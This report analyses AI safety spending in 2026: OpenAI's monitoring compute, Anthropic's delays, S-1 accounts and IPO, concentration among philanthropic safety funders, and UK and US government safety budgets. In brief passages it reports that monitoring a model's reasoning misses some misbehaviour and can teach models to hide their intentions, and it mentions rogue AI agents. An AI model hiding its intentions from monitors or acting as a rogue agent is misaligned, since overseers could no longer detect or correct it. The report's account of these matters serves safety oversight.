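OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference (running the models) that it monitors. It covers all inference with Astra, and all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, can use tools. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute this represents, so the figure is easy to misread, especially since its 2023 pledge to the Superalignment team was also for 20%.

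If the monitored work takes up a share *m* of all compute, the overhead is 0.2*m* of the total. The table applies this to a budget of $50 billion a year.

| Share of compute monitored | Overhead as a share of all compute | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| 25% | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $5 billion |
| 100% | 20% | $10 billion |

The last row is unrealistic because much of OpenAI's compute serves customers, and a company spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research. But even the cost in the first row is large compared with philanthropy. If OpenAI monitored 5.7% of its compute for a year, the overhead would equal the $566 million in grants that the funder bulletin lists for 2025. The monitoring protects one company's research, though, while many of the grants pay for work that others can use.

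OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring. It also can't get more chips immediately, so in the short run the monitoring has to take compute from other work. For example, a research team with 30 units of compute that needs 5 for monitoring would have 25 left for its own work, a cut of one-sixth. If the team does capability research, the monitoring also slows the development of new models.

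Unlike the 2023 pledge, which was a share of a fixed amount of compute, the overhead has the advantage of growing automatically as OpenAI does more of the work it covers. However, OpenAI could shrink it by monitoring less, and the amount of compute is a poor measure of how much protection it provides. OpenAI's own earlier research found that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses some misbehaviour and can teach the model to hide its intentions.

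### Anthropic's delays and transfers

In August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were strong enough for it not to slow down. But it suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Suspending the tests was cautious, but it temporarily left Anthropic with less evidence about what its models could do. A pause can therefore have downsides without adding to safety work.

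Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Only part of this transfer counts as safety work, because customers will pay for all three. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its model weights against theft. This delay is similarly hard to classify because it serves both the company and the public.

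On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These moves are better evidence of a shift towards safety than the transfer of product engineers, because many of these people had been doing capability work.

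Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, so the latest group is about 2% of the staff. Adding the dozens who moved earlier and the 150 product engineers brings the share to a little over 5%, if the groups don't overlap.

Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* describes a trial in which the company will wait 14 days before using a more capable new model to help build the next one. Researchers can examine the model during that time.

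Amodei said that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If a developer with a three-month lead paused for six weeks while its rivals kept going, it would lose half that lead.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* on 26 October with accounts for the first half of the year, and added third-quarter accounts in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) describes the amendment in detail. The table combines these figures with the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total minus the first-half figure.

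| 2026, in billions of dollars | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| All operating expenses | 17.0 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Compute spending was 57% of revenue over the nine months. As with the first-half figures, none of these line items separates safety work from capability work.

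Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blamed the return to a loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under longer contracts, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. Most of it came from accounting rules that count the rising value of notes convertible into shares as a loss, so the figure doesn't measure what Anthropic spent.

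An Anthropic disclosure gives a rare indication of how much revenue a company could lose by enforcing its rules on customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is more than its operating loss for the period. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms, but faster enforcement would still reduce revenue, as Anthropic tells investors.

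Anthropic's purchase commitments are much larger than the amounts in its accounts. It has signed contracts and leases for about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and expects to spend about half of that before the end of 2030. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is conditional or can be cancelled by Anthropic or its suppliers. For example, either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice after early 2027.

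Anthropic has about $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion, so the company has to keep growing or draw on its reserves to pay for compute and everything else. Its reserves are ample for now. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before the share sale.

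### The cost of waiting

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also called more capable models essential for attracting customers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use. Many of them could quickly spend less if a rival released a better model, but much of Anthropic's compute bill would stay the same.

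If the $69.8 billion is spread evenly over the year, about $8 billion falls due during a six-week delay. While a training run waits, Anthropic can use its chips to serve customers, which may even reduce the expensive compute it has to rent at short notice. Smaller research projects also continue. While demand exceeds supply, the financial cost of waiting is therefore mainly the extra revenue that a better model would have earned, rather than the $8 billion.

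In a slump, the commitments would leave Anthropic with spare chips that it had to pay for anyway, so a safety experiment on them would add little expense beyond the staff's time. But the company would also have less money and more reason to rush out a model that might bring customers back.

Mowshowitz (2026) raises another concern in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. He argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to accept real costs for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slower pace to apply across the industry. The November delay suggests that it will slow down on its own, at least for a few weeks. His first point is harder to dismiss, since a company would have little reason to play down safety costs if it thought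 investors welcomed them.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* covers Anthropic's warnings that AI could threaten humanity and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. These warnings are weak evidence about safety spending. Companies usually publish long lists of risks before selling shares, as finance professor Jay Ritter points out in the article, and a company can publish a warning without spending anything on safety.

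### Why investors might pay for safety

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects safety failures to also cost shareholders money, through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

Anthropic already faces some of these pressures. Advocacy groups allege in a lawsuit that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). In October, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products. Anthropic also told investors that it may be unable to buy enough insurance, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Without enough insurance, Anthropic would bear more of the cost of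 an accident itself, which gives it more reason to prevent one.

A high market value can strengthen the financial case for a delay. In an invented example, waiting six weeks costs a company $3 billion in profit, and a serious incident would take 5%, or $75 billion, off its market value of $1.5 trillion. Shareholders gain from the delay if it lowers the chance of the incident by more than four percentage points, since 4% of $75 billion is $3 billion. If the company were worth a tenth as much and the delay cost the same, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 40 points.

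Like the other commercial arguments for safety, this one justifies spending to prevent break-ins at customers' systems much better than it justifies research into dangers that may not appear for years.

### What the share sale shows

Investors pressed Anthropic for a lower valuation before the sale, but apparently not over safety. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that some institutions wanted $1.5–1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion. The reported reasons were unsettled markets, too many bets on AI, political opposition to data centres and doubts about when the big technology companies would profit from AI, with no mention of delays for safety.

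Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 on 18 November, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher the next day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers could already read about the month-long training delay in the prospectus, so the sale suggests that a delay of that length doesn't deter investors from backing a fast-growing company. The sale doesn't show how they would react to a year-long delay, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

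Anthropic's shareholders also have limited power to object. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and make the company less attractive to employees who own stock. Investors would have more influence if Anthropic needed more capital to meet its commitments.

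Anthropic has plenty of money for now. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* estimates that it received about $79.4 billion from its IPO. Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He announced the six-week delay eleven days later, when the company could easily afford it.

OpenAI may feel more pressure. According to The Next Web, the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and is preparing its own listing. It would have to ask investors to fund both its losses and the monitoring it doesn't charge for. Yet the prospect of a listing didn't stop OpenAI from pausing training and shelving a model.

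On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that investors will tolerate safety costs while money is plentiful and incidents are recent. There is little sign that they demanded the spending. Incidents, dangerous test results and executives' own judgement explain the changes in spending better than investor pressure does.

### Reaction or lasting change

OpenAI's pauses look mostly reactive. The first came within weeks of the Hugging Face hack and the Astra results, and the company resumed its largest run after ten more days. Another problem then led it to pause again. This pattern is compatible with real concern, but the company could stop pausing if a year passed without an embarrassing failure.

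Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of a lasting change. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that the company had raised its standards for training the next generation of models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by ...". Still, Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide whether it has been met. The embedded evaluators it has promised to admit might give outsiders a better view.

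Some types of safety spending are likely to last longer than others. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which is useful but largely a one-off effort. Restricted computing clusters, a waiting period and constant monitoring use resources every time the company trains or uses a powerful model. Spending on these measures is likely to last longer, because staff build them into routine work and they continue until someone decides to remove them.

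Staff transfers are easier to reverse, and growth can dilute them even if nobody moves back. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September. If it grew that much again, a group that stayed at 100 people would fall from 1.9% of the staff to 0.7%. To keep the share they gained in 2026, safety teams would need a steady portion of new hires as well as a single large transfer.

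## What does reliance on a few donors do to independent safety work?

Safety researchers outside the AI companies don't have to compete with product teams for an executive's approval, but they still need money for salaries and compute. Most non-profits in the field get it from philanthropic donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave 2.6 times as much as all the other funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* combined.

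### The main funders

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

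The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It now has an "AI resilience" programme covering biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Across all its programmes, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited in the bulletin. By 1 November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

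Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time evaluators. Moskovitz joined SFF as a second funder this year. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July, uses a process similar to SFF's but aims to decide faster. Another newer fund, the Astralis Foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Asia and Europe. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund.

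When these organisations announce money, they may have paid it, approved it for later payment, or only said that they expect to give it. The table shows what supports each of the bulletin's main figures for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 giving | 2026 figure | Evidence for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Partly approved, the rest expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Expected; over $130m was close to approval in June |
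| Longview | $60m | $200m | Expected; a target from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Expected; an upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis | Not listed | $100m | Expected; over $60m "mobilized" by August |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Approved; $63.13m recommended in the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected; no grant list by 1 November |
| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | $11m | Mostly paid; $9.1m by 1 November |
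| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Mostly paid; $7.05m by 1 November |

Only the two smallest rows rely mostly on money already donated. Expected gifts don't always arrive. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan is no longer on the foundation's website and seems not to have gone ahead.

The bulletin's $1 billion for Coefficient Giving covers all catastrophic risks. But Coefficient now expects to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone in 2026, and it counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately, so the bulletin's figure may be about right for AI, at least as a measure of commitments.

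Payments are probably lower than commitments. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. The remaining $1 billion is too little to cover the AI and biosecurity commitments, let alone its other causes, so the commitments most likely include money due in later years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these grants would add about $138 million to commitments but only about $58 million a year to payments, if spread evenly.

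### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounted for 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and 54% of the giving expected in 2026. If $150 million of its $1 billion went to biosecurity, its 2026 share would fall to about 50%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding up the squares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. Funding from the 13 funders listed for 2026 is therefore about as concentrated as if it came from three equal ones.

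The improvement depends on money that donors have not yet given. If Coefficient gives its full $1 billion but the other donors give only half the amount forecast in the bulletin, Coefficient's share will be 70%, almost the same as in 2025.

Counting funds also makes the field look less dependent on a few donors than it is, because one person can supply several funds. SFF's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million in grants, of which Moskovitz is funding $29.03 million (46%) and Tallinn $34.10 million. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, when Tallinn was its only funder, so almost all of its growth came from Moskovitz, who already backs Coefficient. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

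Adding those two sums to Coefficient's billion raises the share to 56%. That overstates what Moskovitz and Tuna provide, because Coefficient also distributes other people's money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025. If they also supplied a fifth of its 2026 AI money, the couple's share would be about 45%.

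What happens to an applicant looking for a second source of money matters more than the percentages. Someone whom Coefficient turns down can get a second opinion from different people at SFF. But having SFF as an alternative gives applicants much less protection if Moskovitz loses interest in the field or loses his fortune.

A grantee's list of supporters can be just as misleading. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters and argues that diversified funding helps the group stay independent and survive changes in funding. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces a record of one Coefficient grant to the group, from September 2025, worth $28.675 million over three years. If the announced total includes that whole grant, Coefficient supplied up to 96% of the money.

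### Shared judgement and missing topics

A donor's mistake does little harm if applicants can go to other donors who judge independently. Suppose each of five donors has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful topic. If their judgements are independent, all five will reject it about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If they all follow the same adviser, they will all reject it 30% of the time.

AI safety donors probably fall somewhere between those extremes. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. So does Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient until last year. The head of that programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. These connections spread expertise, but they also make donors more likely to share blind spots.

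Applicants can add to the problem, because a group that needs a grant to keep its staff has reason to propose what the largest donor already likes. The donor then receives many similar proposals and may take them as evidence that the field agrees with its priorities. In his 2025 letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns of a related danger, the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Yet Coefficient is also starting more organisations itself, and its Project Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives that it wants founders to pursue.

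Smaller donors have different interests. Tallinn favours restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, while Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. People whose ideas don't fit any donor's plans have the most difficulty getting funding. The bulletin lists only six funders as taking general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, or 7.7% of the total. Coefficient invites applications on certain subjects, but it finds most of its grants through its own research.

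A topic can also go unfunded because donors consider it awkward. SFF doesn't want to recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In October it withdrew a grant recommendation for researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable, although he had already received part of the money. Donors are entitled to make such choices, but when there are few of them, people who depend on grants have to consider how each one will react to what they say.

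Sharing donors also exposes grantees to political attack. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, traces funding and personal ties between safety groups and presents them as evidence of a planned campaign. The groups share links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. A common donor shows that groups have similar aims, but not that anyone directed what they said. Still, the accusation would be harder to make if more of the groups had separate funders.

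### When a donor's money disappears

Before 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made Sam Bankman-Fried rich enough to become one of the field's largest donors through his charity, the FTX Future Fund. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, and the bankruptcy estate later recovered money from some recipients. The fund had also given $17.9 million in support to Longview, an organisation that directs other donors' giving, according to the Stanford Review.

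FTX's collapse shows why an approved grant is less secure than money already received. Assuming Coefficient pays FAR.AI's grant in three equal parts, FAR.AI would lose $19.1 million if Coefficient had to stop after the first, and it has probably planned its hiring around that money. If Coefficient had given nothing in 2025, the remaining funders would have had to give 3.6 times what they gave to keep the field's total the same.

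A crash in AI shares could reduce what several donors can give at once. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out 10% a year would provide $37 billion for all causes, and AI safety might get a small part of that. If the shares fell by 80%, the same rate would provide $7.4 billion.

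Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely such a fall is within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher, but this is weak evidence for a forecast. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that a lot of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is also tied to AI. If so, adding them to a group of donors from AI companies protects grantees less than it appears to.

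TNW argues that the money for scrutinising AI would shrink just as the case for scrutiny became stronger. A commenter on Chen's article suggests that a crash in share prices might be fine, because safety funding would be worth less in that world. Which is right depends on the cause of the crash. A stall in AI progress might also reduce the danger, but a price war between developers whose models kept improving would leave safety groups with less money and just as much work.

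### Waiting, duplication and matching

Donors can also waste money by guessing wrongly about each other. Suppose two donors each have $10 million. They agree that a new testing laboratory costing $10 million would do 15 units of good, and each also has a favourite project that would cost the same and do 12. If one funds the laboratory and the other funds a favourite, they do 27 units of good in total. If each waits for the other to fund the laboratory, both fund their favourites and they do 24. If both fund the laboratory, it has twice the money it needs, and the total may be little more than 15.

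Donors can avoid this by sharing plans. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and other funders, so applicants don't have to start again. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) sets out a joint call with Macroscopic for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. But donors who coordinate closely are less likely to correct each other's mistakes.

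Another remedy is a conditional gift. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round if other funders contributed $10 million. Once the others had offered $9 million, the next $1 million would add $11 million to the round, including Tallinn's $10 million, which gives a hesitant donor a strong reason to give.

A fixed threshold also makes donors depend on each other. In the tentative list published at launch, the other funders' contributions came to about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without him the total would have been only about $9.3 million, and his withdrawal could have cost the round about $15 million unless someone else filled the gap. By November Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million, so it had probably passed the threshold comfortably.

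Tallinn is using a more gradual form of matching for a prize to encourage safety inspections between frontier developers. He will give at least $5 million unconditionally and up to $5 million more, apparently at one dollar for every two from others, so a small shortfall in their donations loses only a little matching money. Either kind of match adds less to safety funding than it seems to if Tallinn would otherwise have given the money to another safety project.

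### Competition for grants

Small grants that anyone can apply for are highly competitive. In one 2026 round, grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications (5.7%). The grants totaled $1 million and averaged about $30,000. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

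Grantmaking.ai's screening removed 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed only 91, so these rates don't show that hundreds of good projects went without money. But if all 33 winners were among those 91, the other 58 got nothing. Funding them at the average amount would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of the giving forecast in the bulletin for 2026.

Competing for grants also takes applicants' time. If each of the 581 applications took ten hours (an invented figure), applicants spent 5,810 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work, competing for $1 million. BlueDot Impact tries to reduce this time by offering grants of up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes.

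Delays are another problem, and they can arise even when money is plentiful, as in SFF's 2026 main round. SFF expected to give $14–28 million but recommended more than twice the top of that range. Applications closed on 22 April, and the results came out on 30 September. Few small non-profits can comfortably wait five months to find out whether they can pay their staff. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, wrote that it had "created confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

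Part of the confusion was about a new panel of outside organisations that SFF consulted on 30–35 disputed grants. Earlier messages had wrongly suggested that the panel could approve or veto them. It gives only non-binding opinions, but one member, FAR.AI, lists SFF as one of its main supporters. In a small field, the people who know enough to judge an application often depend on the same donor as the applicant.

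The Long-Term Future Fund was an important source of small grants, making 100–200 a year until 2024. It recorded only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $0.9 million. Most of the rest of the old fund's money is going to existing applicants through Lightcone Commons. The new fund had not published any grants by 1 November.

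BlueDot Impact has filled much of the gap, with 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. In September it also took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million, more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. Small applicants therefore still have somewhere to apply, but much of BlueDot's money comes from the largest donor.

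### Donors with an interest in AI companies

Some donors could lose money if the research they fund harms an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because much of its wealth is in OpenAI. If its stake were worth $100 billion, a critical study that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1 billion, four times the bulletin's estimate of what it will give to AI safety this year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, also leads the team that chooses the AI resilience grants.

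Other donors have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. Those investments don't show what the donors own today, or that any grant has been affected. Early investors may have bought shares because they hoped to make the company safer. A researcher criticising Anthropic would still have reason to want a donor with no such history.

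When Coefficient invests in companies as part of its AI and biosecurity work, it will normally donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation immediately, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures then has a financial interest in the companies, which is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent.

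This removes the most direct conflict, but the policy covers only shares that Coefficient receives through its own investments, not everything its donors own. Coefficient may also benefit indirectly, because it has supported the malaria charity for 15 years and the charity will need less of its cash if the shares do well. That is a much weaker incentive than keeping the profits. Coefficient also requires its staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50 from grantees and to get approval before accepting outside payments. These rules address favours to individuals but not the interests of major donors.

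Gifts from AI company employees are harder to assess because they come from many people with different views. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it has no idea how much Anthropic's potential donors will give. Money from former employees who have sold their shares would raise fewer concerns than money from current staff whose wealth still depends on the company.

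The Astralis Foundation avoids the question by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. This makes its independence easy to explain, though the bulletin's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies. The rule also excludes much of the new money expected for the field, because that money belongs to people whose donations Astralis refuses.

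AI companies also fund outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, which put some distance between the companies and the grant decisions. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum last announced grantees in December 2025, and the fund now appears to be winding down.

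Some company grants also promote the donor's products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of its own services. The credits can fund useful experiments but not salaries, and a researcher who wants to use a competitor's service needs other funding.

A much larger company fund may follow. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that Anthropic plans, subject to shareholders' approval, to put 5% of its shares into a company it wholly owns. The shares would be worth $75 billion if Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of the fund, so the sum should not be counted as safety funding. Any safety grants from the fund would come from a donor that Anthropic controls.

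### The case for a few large donors

Concentrated funding has advantages, especially when a project needs a lot of money quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up a research institute 12 days after their first conversation. He would have needed 330 grants of the average size that grantmaking.ai awards to raise that much. The institute starts its first research term in January and is still looking for other donors, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. A large first grant can thus get a project far enough along for others to join.

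Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Few groups of small donors could commit that much. Multi-year grants let organisations offer researchers secure jobs, which matters when AI companies can pay far more.

Large donors can also afford more expertise. Coefficient can afford dozens of grantmakers for AI, while a donor giving $100,000 a year can't afford one. Coefficient also has a record of backing ideas early. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to about 100 per group, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient chose this example itself, but it shows that a donor can help a field before most people take it seriously.

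Tuna told Stanford PACS that philanthropy's advantage is its freedom to take risks, since governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders. This is a better argument for private giving than for having one dominant donor, because a strange but promising idea would have more chances of being funded if there were several large donors.

Faster grantmaking also means fewer checks. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That is sensible for small grants and clearly good proposals, but on a grant of tens of millions, an error by two people could shape a whole area of research. Staff already have too little time to examine every proposal closely.

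Large donors can keep some of these advantages while letting more people decide. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–$500,000 each, from which they can approve faster grants outside its main rounds. They can disagree with one another and back projects that a central committee would reject. But the money still comes from SFF's funders, so all of these budgets would be at risk if those funders stopped giving.

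## How well are government AI safety bodies funded?

Tax revenue is a steadier source of money than one donor's fortune, but a government safety body depends on politicians for its budget, its leadership and sometimes its freedom to publish.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart test frontier models and help write technical standards. AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US body is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The US body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK body's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to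 the White House*.

### The UK budget

In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gives AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Those four years add up to £240 million, the amount Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported when the government settled its budgets in June 2025. Some press articles, such as Mint's, quote the £240 million next to the £66 million a year, and readers can easily mistake them for separate sums.

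The plan cut AISI's cash budget by 9% after the first year and then froze it. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations", while DSIT's overall research budget grows faster than inflation. The yearly amounts may change because DSIT can move money between years and programmes.

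The October 2026 Budget included an additional £120 million for AISI, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it. The same release spreads £23 million for another institute "over the next three years". If AISI's money is also spread over three years, starting in April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it is spread over two, the budget will rise to £120 million a year, then fall back to £60 million. A temporary increase like that is easier to spend on compute than on permanent staff.

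AISI will also have more to do. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, share its expertise with other countries and offer companies independent evaluations of their models. Some of the £120 million will presumably pay for these tasks instead of deeper testing.

Larger totals for "AI security" mostly cover work other than AI safety. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, counts £415 million, of which £120 million (29%) goes to AISI and the rest to biosecurity and cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, which fits the definition of safety work better than most of the £415 million. techUK also points out that the government's plan for developing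 third-party assurance has no dedicated funding, although a scheme for buying research from British companies now covers AI assurance.

### The US budget

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the US centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

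An authorisation permits spending, but Congress provides the money separately, through appropriations, and can provide less than it authorised or nothing. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman also supported an increase but wanted to settle the number later.

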